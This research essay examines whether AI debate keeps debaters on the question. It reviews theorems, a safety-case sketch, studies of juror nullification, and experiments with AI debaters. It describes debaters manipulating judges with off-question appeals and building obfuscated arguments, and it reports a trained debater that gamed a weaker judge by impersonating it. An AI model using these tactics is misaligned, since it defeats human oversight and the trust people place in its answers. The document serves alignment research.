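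Collman accepts that debate can fail in many ways, but thinks the more exotic failures are much less likely when the judge sees only about 1,000 characters from each debater. His own argument differs from worries about mind hacking because it doesn't depend on the judge believing anything false. That also leaves the first half of the dilemma unanswered, since a judge who knows the truth and chooses well doesn't seem to need protection.

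His answer is that once well-behaved systems sometimes ignore questions for good reasons, a non-answer is no longer strong evidence of misalignment, meaning that the system is pursuing something other than what people want. Bad non-answers are then harder to detect than they would be if well-behaved systems always answered the question, when any non-answer would be a warning sign.

A non-answer can become much weaker evidence of misalignment if aligned systems also ignore questions. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5% chance that a system is misaligned, and that a misaligned system ignores half of the questions it receives. If aligned systems never ignore questions, a single non-answer proves misalignment. If they ignore 40% of questions, a non-answer raises the chance of misalignment from 5% to only about 6%.

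Collman partly concedes the objection. He agrees that ignoring questions is a problem only where manipulation is possible, but he thinks manipulation will always be possible, because all humans have inconsistencies that optimal play would exploit. He is much less sure when debaters short of optimal play would start exploiting them. His claim that the question will go unanswered doesn't depend on manipulation, which matters only to his claim that this is dangerous.

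How easily a non-answer can hide manipulation also depends on what it says. If a debater announces a fire, the judge can look for smoke, and a false alarm would still count against the system. A proposal to reduce existential risk might take years to check, and until then the judge couldn't tell whether they had made a justified exception or been manipulated.

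## Do the proofs about debate rule this out?

Irving and colleagues proved that optimal play in debate gives the right answer to a very large class of questions. This seems to contradict Collman, who expects optimal play to leave most questions unanswered. Other researchers have since proved similar results under more realistic conditions. In the newest result, from 2026, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

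The proofs and Collman's argument can both be right. The proofs all assume that when a debate gets down to a question simple enough for the judge, the judge answers that question, whereas the judge in Collman's argument may have a reason not to.

### The 2018 theorem

In the theorem, a fixed procedure called H replaces the human judge. It reads the question q and the debate, and outputs 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob wins. H must run in polynomial time, which means its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

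Suppose Alice makes one statement, x, and Bob makes one reply, y. Alice can be sure of winning exactly when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

or in words, when there is some x that wins against every y. Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, these formulas cover every problem in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and as much time as it likes. The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, we can choose a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer. With only one debater, such a judge could handle just the problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check once somebody has found them.

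Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are 169 primes up to 1,000, when there are 168. She also has to say how many are in each half of the range. The true counts are 95 up to 500 and 73 above it, so if her two numbers add up to 169, at least one is wrong. Say she claims 95 and 74. Bob points to the upper half, and Alice has to divide her 74 between 501–750 and 751–1,000. After about ten halvings, only one number is left, and Alice has made a false claim about whether it is prime. The judge tests that number and Bob wins. If Alice had said 168 and kept telling the truth, Bob would never have had a false count to point to.

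The judge only has to do some addition and test one number, which stays manageable even for ranges that nobody could count directly. There are about 10^30 numbers up to 2^100, but 100 halvings narrow them to one.

Bob has the harder job, because he has to know which half contains the lie. In the theorem he can always work this out, since his computing power is unlimited. Real debaters can't always do so, and Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results as "analogies only".

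### Flaws that neither debater can find

The first extension of the theorem still assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and colleagues had found that dishonest debaters exploited ambiguous words, switching to whichever meaning suited them as the debate went on. They therefore let a debater question a copy of the opponent saved earlier in the debate, which has no record of what happened afterwards. A debater who keeps changing what a word means will contradict the copy. In theory, this cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long.

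The next problem was harder to fix. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described "obfuscated arguments", which both debaters know are wrong somewhere, though neither can find the mistake. Collman helped develop the debate rules used in this work.

An obfuscated argument is easy to build. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim, F. She picks some statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and argues for F in two steps:

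1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these steps is false, but nobody knows which. Alice can split each step in the same way, which gives four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, and each has about a 0.1% chance of being the false one. Bob may know for other reasons that F is false, but he has to say where the argument fails, and he can only guess.

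Barnes and Christiano found that they could build arguments like this for every physics question they had been studying, and that honest arguments didn't look reliably different. In two honest arguments they wrote for comparison, expanding less than half of the argument already took around 30 claims, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to favor the honest side. They concluded that if the debaters have limited computing power, we can trust only conclusions that a debater could check in full. In complexity terms, this reduces the problems debate can solve from PSPACE or NEXP to MA, the class of problems with a proof short enough to write down and check in polynomial time, with some help from random sampling.

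### Proofs for debaters with limited computing power

One response is to accept that limit and save as much human effort as possible within it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) considers a model that drafts a long legal contract. A misplaced comma can cost millions, but paying experts to read every draft during training would be far too expensive. In the paper's protocols, the debaters write out the whole chain of reasoning, and a human judges only a small, fixed number of steps, however long the chain is. The honest debater needs only polynomial time to win, even against a liar with unlimited computing power.

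The drawback is that somebody has to write the whole argument. The original proposal was attractive partly because the debaters could leave most of the argument unwritten and expand only the disputed part.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) restores that feature. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability. Alice then picks one of the smaller claims and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. Bob no longer has to find the flaw in Alice's argument, because she has to find an error in his probabilities.

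For the four claims above, Bob can say that each is 75% likely to be true. This is accurate as far as anyone can tell, and Alice can't show otherwise unless she knows which claim is false. Bob can always find probabilities that look right to Alice without doing much more computation than she does.

But honest arguments can also lose this way. Suppose Alice's conclusion requires 1,000 claims to be true, and they all are. Bob gives each claim a probability of 99.9%, which implies that about one is false and so casts doubt on the conclusion. Alice can hardly win by arguing that 99.9% should have been 100%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win for an honest Alice only if she can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. If she can't, the protocol rejects her claim even when it is true.

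The guarantee for an honest Bob is also weaker than in the earlier work, because he wins only on average over many questions and his winning strategy depends on what Alice does. The first version of the proof had an error in its definition of stability. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed it, and are now co-authors. The corrected version is from July 2026.

### Two thirds of the papers, or 50 out of 99

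The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen then designed a simpler protocol. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) imagine that Alice has to defend a statistical assumption in her social science research. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if most papers in the field are correct and support it.

Alice says that two thirds of the papers do. If she is wrong and at most half do, then at least one sixth of all the papers must be false entries on her list. Bob picks one paper from the list at random, so his chance of finding a false entry is at least

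(1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4

He doesn't need to know in advance which entries are false. If he checks 11 papers picked this way, he has about a 4% chance of missing every false entry.

Now suppose Alice says that 50 out of 99 papers support the assumption. One false entry would turn the majority into a minority, so a random pick may have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The protocol instead lets him object that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. If he can show this, she loses immediately, even if all 50 papers do support her.

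Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number, ρ, from the branch of mathematics that studies how many queries an algorithm needs. Each sub-claim gets a weight, and any set of errors that would reverse the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights under this condition. If Bob picks each sub-claim with a probability proportional to its weight, his chance of picking a false one is at least 1/ρ.

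For the two-thirds claim, ρ is 4, and for 50 papers out of 99 it is 50. If an argument needs all n of its claims to be true, its ρ is n, so the long chains that gave Barnes and Christiano trouble do badly on this measure.

A single paper may still be too much for a human to judge, so Alice has to split that claim as well, and the debate can go through several levels. If her original claim is false and ρ is 4 at each level, Bob has at least a 1/4 chance of staying on a false claim each time. His chance of ending on a falsehood that a human can recognize is then at least (1/4)^d at depth d, or 1 in 64 with three levels. Repeating the three-level debate 191 times would catch a lying Alice with 95% probability. Checking every branch of three levels with 99 claims each would take 970,299 human judgments.

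Honesty is a dominant strategy in this protocol, so each debater does best by being honest whatever the other does. An honest Alice with a suitable argument always wins, and an honest Bob wins with near certainty if the debate runs enough times. This holds for each individual question. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on the same kind of problem if it can access human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers.

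### What the proofs assume about the judge

The results differ in what they require of the debaters:

| Result | Computing power | Condition on the argument | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 theorem | Unlimited for both debaters | None | Optimal play gives the right answer |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Polynomial for the honest debater, unlimited for the liar | Short enough to write out in full | The honest debater is likely to win |
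| Prover-estimator debate | Bob needs somewhat more than Alice | Stable | An honest Alice wins, and an honest Bob wins on average |
| Sensitivity-based debate | Alice must be able to solve the sub-questions | Sensitivity of at most ρ at each level | Honesty is a dominant strategy |

The proofs are much more alike in how they treat the judge. All of them concern yes-or-no problems, but these can cover longer answers by asking "Is this a correct answer?" In the 2018 theorem, the judge is the fixed function H. In the three later results, human judgment is an oracle, which answers a question without revealing how it reached the answer. Li and colleagues write O(u) for the human judgment "on a particular question u". If u is "Is 2 + 2 equal to 4?", then O(u) is yes.

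Collman's argument attacks this last assumption. His judge knows that 2 + 2 is 4, but may still return "no" if Bob argues convincingly that this answer would do more good. The answer then depends on u, but also on what else Bob has said and how the verdict will affect later debates.

Allowing the oracle to make mistakes doesn't solve this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended their 2023 results to an oracle whose answers are partly random, to capture the fuzziness of human judgment. But they assume that the oracle answers each question independently, with probabilities that depend only on the question. Such an oracle can represent a judge who is unsure or inconsistent, but Collman's judge changes the answer for a reason, and the debaters can look for such reasons.

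All of this is consistent with the theorems. Suppose we replace H in the 2018 theorem with a judge who outputs 1 whenever picking Alice would do more good than picking Bob. The reasoning about alternating turns still works, but optimal play now solves a different problem, which is whether Alice can open with something so valuable that Bob can't beat it. For this judge, the theorem's mathematics supports Collman's conclusion.

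In the oracle proofs, the right answer is whatever a very long computation would produce if it could consult the oracle at every step. The results can be read in two ways, depending on what the oracle represents. If it represents how people actually decide, including the exceptions they make for good causes, debate will faithfully reproduce those exceptions. If it represents what people believe, the proofs don't cover a debate whose judge knowingly gives a different answer, because that judge isn't the oracle. The difference matters in practice because Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in their account of training, take the oracle's answers to the judge's queries from human raters.

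The assumption is safe when a machine can do the final check. A program that tests whether 751 is prime gives the same answer whether or not Bob knows how to cure a disease, so the theorem rules out Collman's problem for counting primes. But people want debate mainly for questions whose final steps need human judgment. Removing the second debater doesn't avoid the assumption. The proofs in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) involve a single AI but still depend on an oracle.

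Even rare exceptions could do a lot of damage, because the protocols use so few human judgments that each one matters a lot. In the three-level example, Alice had to survive 191 repetitions before we could be 95% confident in her. Suppose she is honest, but in 1% of the repetitions Bob persuades the human to give a false answer for the greater good. If these exceptions are independent, she survives all 191 only about 15% of the time.

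In the formal protocol, Bob can't do this. He can only object that an argument is too sensitive or pick the next sub-claim. Real debaters, however, write sentences. Limiting them to fixed answers is a practical remedy, but it has its own drawbacks. Even in an honest debate, a correct verdict doesn't determine what else the transcript conveys, as Holland, Zhu and Xue found in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026).

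### The judge in a safety case

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has tried to work out what we would need besides a theorem. In May 2025 it published a sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the sketch, an AI company trains a system with debate and lets it do AI research inside an isolated data center. The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate, which was then unpublished, though UK AISI expected the argument to apply to other protocols too.

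The argument about honesty compares a trained debater with M, a hypothetical process that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and asks a simulated human to judge every line of debate. M would take far too much computation to run. The argument has to show first that the debater gives nearly the same answers as M, and then that M's answers are mostly true. The theorems help only with the first step. If people sometimes reward valuable information over a direct answer, M's simulated human does too, and a perfect debate protocol would copy that habit.

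For the second step, UK AISI assumes "good human input". It expects random errors to cancel out during training, so it worries only about systematic ones, such as those caused by bias or emotion. The safety case would have to show that people's judgments don't contain too many of these errors, and that the model simulating the people doesn't add too many more. UK AISI suggests testing the judges in trial debates on subjects where the right answer is known, such as mathematics. It points out that good results there may not carry over to other subjects, and that nobody knows how low the error rate has to be. It expects this to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case.

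Collman's judge would make an unusual kind of systematic error by believing the right thing and deciding otherwise. A trial debate could reveal this only if researchers recorded both the judge's belief and the verdict, and if the debaters had something valuable enough to tempt the judge. Weak debaters arguing about textbook problems might never produce such a case.

UK AISI also limits the system to research questions that don't involve value judgments, where it expects less moral and emotional bias. But the judges still have values. Someone judging a debate about computer memory can care about existential risk as much as anyone else, and a debater can bring it up.

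A final check in the sketch addresses the problem more directly. A version of the model debates questions about each research paper from the data center, including whether it is "informative relative to the original question", and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. An off-question paper should fail this test if the judge of the new debate answers the question about relevance. UK AISI acknowledges that a true but subtly misleading paper could still pass.

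In the comments, readers challenged the assumption about human input. Wei Dai worried that debaters would push real or simulated judges into questions unlike any they had considered, where people reason slowly and may accept bad arguments that are hard to talk them out of. Irving replied that a protocol could assume people are usually right about familiar questions, and report uncertainty when a debate strays too far from them. He accepted that the method wouldn't be competitive if too many important questions were unfamiliar. Such a protocol might also help with Collman's problem, since a judge who keeps to the question in ordinary debates may stop when a debater raises the stakes.

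Another commenter found it hard to believe that two superhuman debaters would end up explaining difficult truths to the judge, and expected a "manipulation tug-of-war" instead. The sketch assumes a system that isn't extremely superhuman, but the commenter thought little time would pass between AI that is good enough to help and AI that is radically superhuman. A member of the UK AISI team was also unsure whether honesty would win and wanted to see experiments with better debaters. They thought that splitting a debate into smaller and smaller claims makes honesty more likely to win, because a debater can lose over a single inconsistency or manipulative move and can't hide it among many other claims.

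That is a good reply if the manipulation involves a bad argument that the opponent can expose. It is weaker against a true but irrelevant statement, because Collman's judge already knows the statement is irrelevant before the opponent points it out.

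## Do human judges keep to the question they are told to decide?

Collman's argument depends on a judge who can see which debater answered the question but votes for the other one. Psychologists and lawyers were studying people in similar positions long before anyone proposed AI debate. Jurors sometimes acquit defendants who plainly broke the law, politicians answer a different question from the one they were asked, and judges of student debates sometimes vote for a team that refuses to argue the set topic.

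None of these studies concerns AI debate, so applying their findings to it is an inference. The speakers were human, and the verdicts did not change them the way training changes an AI debater. Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model slightly so that it does more of whatever wins.

### Do people notice a change of question?

A judge may reward a non-answer because they haven't noticed it. Rogers and Norton (2011), in *The Artful Dodger*, showed 333 people a four-minute clip from a mock political debate. Some heard the moderator ask a candidate about universal health care, and others heard a question about illegal drug use. The candidate gave the same answer about health care in both versions. Afterward, 85% of those who heard the health care question could pick it from a list of four, compared with 45% of those who heard the drug question (φ = 0.43, where φ measures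 the correlation between two yes-or-no variables). Another 40% of the drug question group thought the question had been about health care.

How many people remembered the question depended on what they were told to listen for. Among those who heard the drugs question, 39% remembered it when they had no particular instructions, 25% when Rogers and Norton had told them to think about whether they liked the speakers, and 69% when they had to watch for whether the speakers answered. In another experiment, with 288 people, leaving the question on the screen raised the figure from 39% to 88%. All these figures probably overstate how often people notice dodges in ordinary life, where they don't have four options to guess from.

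People were also more likely to notice a dodge when the answer was further from the question. In an audio version with 243 listeners, 54% remembered the question about drugs, but 70% remembered one about the War on Terror. They also rated the candidate lower for the more obvious dodge. On a six-point scale covering trust, liking, honesty and ability, he scored 2.75 for dodging the terrorism question, 3.28 for dodging the drugs question and 3.46 for answering the question about health care. In an experiment with 275 people, the candidate scored higher when he dodged the drugs question fluently (3.24) than when he stumbled through an answer to the question he was asked (2.78).

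A debate judge can usually see the question in writing and is told to decide who answered it, the conditions that helped people most in these experiments. The judge in Collman's example would almost certainly notice the dodge, since a plan to reduce existential risk is also nothing like an answer to "What is 2 + 2?" The risk of an unnoticed dodge is greater with debaters who fall short of optimal play, because Collman expects them to start by adjusting the question slightly.

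The low scores for obvious dodges don't necessarily count against Collman. Listeners who noticed the change of question disliked it, but the candidate hadn't used it to warn them about a fire or tell them anything else they urgently needed to know.

### Jurors who set the law aside

In 1670, an English jury acquitted William Penn and William Mead of preaching to an unlawful assembly. The two were plainly guilty, but the jurors thought the prosecution was political, and a higher court upheld their power to acquit. Lawyers call it jury nullification when jurors acquit despite knowing what the law says and what the defendant did. *Jury Nullification* (Horowitz, Kerr and Niedermeier, 2001) gives later examples from the United States, where northern juries refused to convict people under the Fugitive Slave Act and juries during Prohibition refused to convict people for selling liquor.

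American courts accept that juries have the power to ignore the law but generally won't tell them about it. In a 1972 case, Judge Leventhal compared the law to a speed limit. Drivers go slightly over a limit of 65, and if the limit were raised to the speed they actually drive, they would exceed that too. He feared that juries who knew about their power would use it far too often.

Irwin Horowitz tested how juries respond to being told they can set the law aside, in an experiment that *When Ethics and Empirics are Entwined* calls classic. Forty-five six-person mock juries each heard one of three cases with clear evidence of guilt: a murder during a robbery, a death caused by a drunk driver, or a nurse's mercy killing of a cancer patient. Juries told explicitly that they could set the law aside were more lenient toward the nurse and harsher toward the drunk driver, but the instruction made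 no difference in the robbery case. A milder instruction that only touched on the jury's power did not affect verdicts in any case.

Horowitz's *Jury Nullification* (1988) later studied what happens when lawyers, as well as the judge, raise nullification. *Juror Decision Making and Euthanasia* (Scott, Bell and colleagues, 2022) reports that Horowitz's jurors were again more lenient about the mercy killing and harsher about the drunk driving. It also describes a new online experiment in which 618 people each read about a woman who had killed a dying man in severe pain. An eyewitness had seen her do it, and she had confessed. Half the versions told participants to apply the law as given and not to let sympathy influence them. The other half told them to respect the law, but said that nothing should stop them from acquitting if applying it would lead to an injustice.

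Not-guilty votes rose from 15% with the strict instruction to 30% with the permissive one, making the odds of acquittal about 2.4 times as high. The permissive instruction had more effect on people who already approved of euthanasia. Some of those who acquitted said the evidence showed murder but the act was merciful, so they understood the question and chose not to decide by it.

The 15% figure is more relevant to Collman, whose judge is told to pick the best answer and given no permission to do otherwise. It looks too low to support his conclusion. If that rate held whatever the debater said, non-answers would usually lose, so optimal debaters would answer the question.

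But an average acquittal rate doesn't show how much the rate varies between cases. In Scott and colleagues' experiment, 10% of participants acquitted a woman who had bludgeoned the patient, while 31% acquitted one who had given a lethal injection. Debaters choose what to say, so the relevant figure is the rate for the most persuasive case anyone could make, which no experiment with a few fixed stories can measure. The participants also knew that their verdicts wouldn't send anyone to prison or set anyone free, and they spent about 16 minutes on the task without discussing it with anyone.

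People who are allowed to follow their conscience may also become more open to influences that have nothing to do with it. *Jury Nullification Instructions as Amplifiers of Bias* describes a 2006 experiment by Horowitz and colleagues in which irrelevant information about a crime victim's character affected jurors more when they knew they could set the law aside. If debate judges are similar, telling them to use their discretion in emergencies could make them easier to sway in ordinary debates too.

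It is unclear how explicit the permission has to be. Meissner, Brigham and Pfeifer gave 240 people a mercy-killing case and, according to Scott and colleagues, found that mild and explicit instructions reduced guilty verdicts by similar amounts. Horowitz, however, found that the milder instruction had no effect.

### When the rule itself seems unfair

Jurors broke the rules much more often in a study by Sommer and colleagues, which Horowitz and colleagues describe. Mock juries decided a civil lawsuit over a woman who died when a defective fuel filter caused her car to explode. Her husband was suing the manufacturer for a million dollars, but he was partly to blame because the company had recalled the car long before the accident and had repeatedly tried to get the part replaced.

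Some juries had to reduce the husband's damages by his share of the blame. They put his share at 40% on average, and none found him blameless. Other juries had the same evidence but had to award him nothing if he bore any blame, a rule people considered less fair. Of these juries, 45% found him blameless, and more than half of the rest found him partly to blame but awarded him money anyway. Most juries under this second rule therefore broke it.

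In nearly all the juries that called him blameless, one juror had said aloud that the rule was unfair. Sommer and colleagues call this person a trigger. In an AI debate, a debater who hasn't answered the question has a strong incentive to act as the trigger.

The case also makes it harder to separate what a judge believes from what a judge decides. Juries that called the husband blameless focused on evidence that supported this finding and tended to ignore the rest. They reported a different view of the facts that made the outcome they wanted legal, without saying that they were disobeying the judge. A debate judge could similarly decide that, in a broad enough sense, Bob did answer the question. Anyone checking the verdicts would then see a judge with an odd view of the answers and might not realize that the judge had set the instructions aside.

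The consequences of a verdict can affect how jurors decide, even when the rule seems fair. In an experiment by Niedermeier, Horowitz and Kerr, mock jurors judged a doctor who had knowingly given a patient blood that nobody had screened for HIV. They were less likely to find the doctor guilty if the penalty was 25 years in prison than if it was a $500 fine, although the evidence and the charge were the same and the penalty has no bearing on whether the doctor did it. In *What's in the Box?*, Yamamoto and Maeder (2021) found a related effect when 83 people discussed an insanity defense for 45 minutes. Those who generally favored punishment said less in support of the defense, even though punishment was legally irrelevant to the verdict.

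These experiments support Collman's picture of a judge who looks beyond the question to the verdict's consequences. But people also follow rules that conflict with their beliefs. *3D-printed models in the courtroom* reports on four mock juries with 13 jurors in total. Ten of the 13 thought the defendant was guilty, but two of the juries acquitted because they found the proof insufficient. One juror said, "we went against our actually natural instincts, which is guilty".

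Jurors may accept a high standard of proof because they can see what it protects. They usually nullify a law because it seems wrong when they have to apply it. *When jurors' moral judgments result in jury nullification* (Peter-Hagene and Ratliff, 2020) examined whether moral outrage at the law links people's views on euthanasia to their verdicts. An instruction to pick the better answer to a sum is unlikely to provoke such outrage. Collman's judge would have to break a reasonable rule because something else matters more, and jury experiments provide little evidence of how readily people do that.

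### Evidence that jurors are supposed to ignore

Judges sometimes tell jurors to disregard evidence they have heard but can't legally use. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. The forbidden evidence shifted verdicts in the direction it supported, and the instruction didn't fully remove the effect. Instructions are especially weak when judges don't explain them, but an explanation can also backfire, as it did in experiments where the forbidden evidence was a previous conviction.

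Some of these jurors probably tried to obey but couldn't put the evidence out of their minds, and others may not have wanted to obey. Horowitz and colleagues cite an experiment by Kassin and Sommers in which jurors disregarded evidence more readily when the judge excluded it as unreliable than when the judge excluded it on due process grounds. The jurors seem to have been less willing to ignore evidence that might well be true. A debate judge may be just as reluctant to ignore a true statement merely because it is irrelevant to the question.

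The meta-analysis shows that instructions to ignore evidence often fail, but the jurors who used forbidden evidence were still trying to decide whether the defendant was guilty. The result therefore doesn't show that people will answer a different question from the one they were given, as Collman's judge does with permitted information.

### A championship won off the topic

American college policy debate resembles AI debate more closely than a trial does, because a judge awards the win to one of two sides and other teams can learn from the result. Teams argue about one set topic all season, and in 2012–13 it was energy policy. In the final of the 2013 National Debate Tournament, Emporia State didn't defend any policy on the topic. Its two debaters argued that debate should also be a home for people it had shut out, including gay Black students like themselves. Northwestern replied that teams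 should debate the topic. Emporia State won 3–2. The team had also won another national championship a week earlier, according to *The Signpost*, a student newspaper.

Three of the five judges published their reasons, and all three had noticed that Emporia State was off topic. Foley (2013), in *2013 Final Round Ballots*, accepted that the team's approach would mean fewer and shallower debates about policy. He voted for the team anyway because he thought opening the activity to more people would do more good for every student. Of all the judges and jurors in this research, he may be the closest to Collman's consequentialist judge, because he knew the set topic and compared the kinds of debate that each side's approach would encourage.

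Scott Harris also voted for Emporia State, although he still believed teams should debate the topic. He had voted for Northwestern in three earlier debates between the two schools. He denied that his ballot endorsed either side's vision of debate, and said his job was to decide who had made the more persuasive arguments. He thought Northwestern should have argued that a win for Emporia State would give other teams an incentive to abandon the topic too. If Northwestern had developed that argument and a few related points, he would most likely have voted for it.

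That is close to the argument that a sensible judge would protect the training signal. Harris found the argument strong but didn't make it on Northwestern's behalf, because he was judging what the debaters had said. So in an AI debate, the debater who answers the question may have to persuade the judge that rewarding non-answers is harmful. Under optimal play, that debater would make the case as well as it can be made.

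Whitmore, who voted for Northwestern, also considered what his vote would encourage. He thought policy debate taught students more about achieving change, and that he should encourage whatever best built the skills for doing so. A judge who cares about consequences can therefore enforce the question.

None of the three judges was clearly breaking a rule. In this kind of debate, the teams also argue about whether they must stick to the topic, and a judge who decides on the arguments can conclude that the case for sticking to it lost. The closest match in AI debate is the sample instruction to reward the most useful true thing, which doesn't mention the question. One final can't show how often judges vote this way.

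Some people called for broader topics after the final. Harris replied that broader topics would make more work for teams who debate the topic and have little effect on those who refuse. College policy debate still has a set topic. The *2026-2027 Resolution Result* from the Cross-Examination Debate Association (CEDA), one of the bodies that run college policy debate, gives this season's topic as American arms transfers.

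Harris also had to consider an appeal to enormous stakes, this time from Northwestern, the side that wanted to keep to the topic. Northwestern argued that debating energy policy trains people to solve problems such as global warming, and that even a 1% chance of an effect mattered because the alternative was extinction. Harris thought there was practically no chance that a handful of debates would make the difference, and gave more weight to the smaller but more likely benefit of including people. Collman's judge might dismiss claims about existential risk for the same reason, but would find it harder to call the effect negligible, because a verdict in AI debate changes the debaters directly, whereas a vote in a college final can affect the climate only through a long chain of other people's choices.

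## What have experiments with AI debaters shown?

Most experiments on debate test whether a judge who knows less than the debaters picks the right answer more often after reading their arguments. This requires questions with known answers, and researchers usually fix the possible answers in advance. That is a good way to learn whether debaters mislead judges, but it can't show whether they would win by ignoring the question, because a debater who has to defend option B can't give any other answer.

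### Stories the judge can't read

The early experiments mostly used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. The debaters can read the passage but the judge can't, and each debater must defend one of the answers. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tried short debates between people. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the arguments didn't make judges significantly more accurate.

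Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, also used human debaters but got a better result with longer debates in which the judge could ask questions. Judges were right 84% of the time, against 74% in consultancy, where a single expert argues for one answer. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as debaters and made them more persuasive. One of their methods was best-of-N, in which a debater writes several arguments and a second model picks the one most likely to win. As the debaters became more persuasive, the judges became more accurate. Model judges reached 76% and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without a debate to read.

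In consultancy, by contrast, a more persuasive consultant made the judge less accurate. But the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, and Julian Michael, in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, considers such a judge far too exploitable. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) repeated the comparison with a better calibrated judge and with debaters trained through self-play. This training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points. Consultants also learned to convince the judge more often, but without a similar gain in accuracy.

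The setup of these comparisons somewhat favors debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, with no opponent to contradict it.

Experiments have shown that training debaters to win can make verdicts more accurate when the debaters can quote a text that the judge can't see. But none of these debaters could have chosen an answer that didn't address the question. A debater could have included an irrelevant appeal in its arguments, but its only material was a story, and stories rarely contain anything the judge urgently needs to know.

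### What if the judge can see everything?

When a debater has a text that the judge can't see, it can help the judge just by quoting it. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic problems, where the judge sees the whole problem and the debaters' only advantage is that they are better at solving it. Debate still beat consultancy, but it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. In one condition, where a debater chose which answer to defend and its opponent took the other side, judges accepted the wrong answer less often than in the matching version of consultancy. However, the debater could choose only from answers that the researchers supplied.

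Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let a debater write its own answer. A proposer solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic says whether it agrees, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. They compared this setup with one in which the same proposer defends its solution without a critic. They scored the judge with macro-F1, which is high only if the judge recognizes both correct and incorrect solutions.

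The critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of debater and judge, and made no measurable difference in the other two. Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairings, judges checked the solutions much less themselves once a critic had spoken, and treated its opinion as testimony. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. They also found that further rebuttals added almost nothing to the first critique.

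The proposer could in principle have written anything, even an essay on disease prevention, but it had no reason to stray from the question. A program scores the solution against hidden tests, so such an essay would count as an incorrect program. The judge had to decide only whether the solution was correct, and nobody trained the proposer on the judge's verdicts.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, question whether the two AI systems should compete at all. In their alternative, two models that disagree look for the premise or step on which the disagreement depends. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. On three sets of expert-level questions, the judge was right 62.1% of the time after this discussion and 49.2% after a standard debate. In the setup they define, one of the two opening answers is right, so choosing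 between them at random would score 50%.

That is a bad result for debate, but these debaters weren't trained to debate and couldn't change sides. Collaboration also works partly because the judge usually accepts whatever the two models agree on, which makes the judge less important. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason honestly. That assumption would be hard to maintain if developers rewarded the models jointly for a judge's approval. Irving and colleagues rejected shared rewards because of this risk. Because the candidate answers were fixed, neither method could have produced an answer that didn't address the question.

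### Training debaters against a weaker judge

These results reveal little about how training on thousands of verdicts changes a debater. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, is the most informative experiment on this question. A debater called Alice solves a competition mathematics problem, a second called Bob criticizes her solution, and a weaker model votes eight times on whether her final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes she wins, and Bob's is the remaining share. The same network plays both roles and learns from both, while the judge stays fixed. In the comparison condition, the judge votes on Alice's solution without any criticism from Bob.

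When Alice was alone, her reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She had learned to fool the judge, for instance by adding remarks that impersonated the judge or Bob. She did this in about 90% of her solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written reasoning shrank from 3,000 words to 500 as it increasingly accepted her claims without checking them.

With Bob in the game, this mostly didn't happen. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when she was alone and 77.3% when a program checked her answers. It then stayed near its peak. Competition here kept the judge about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones as it had been, but didn't make it better. This is a smaller benefit than the one Khan and colleagues found with hidden texts.

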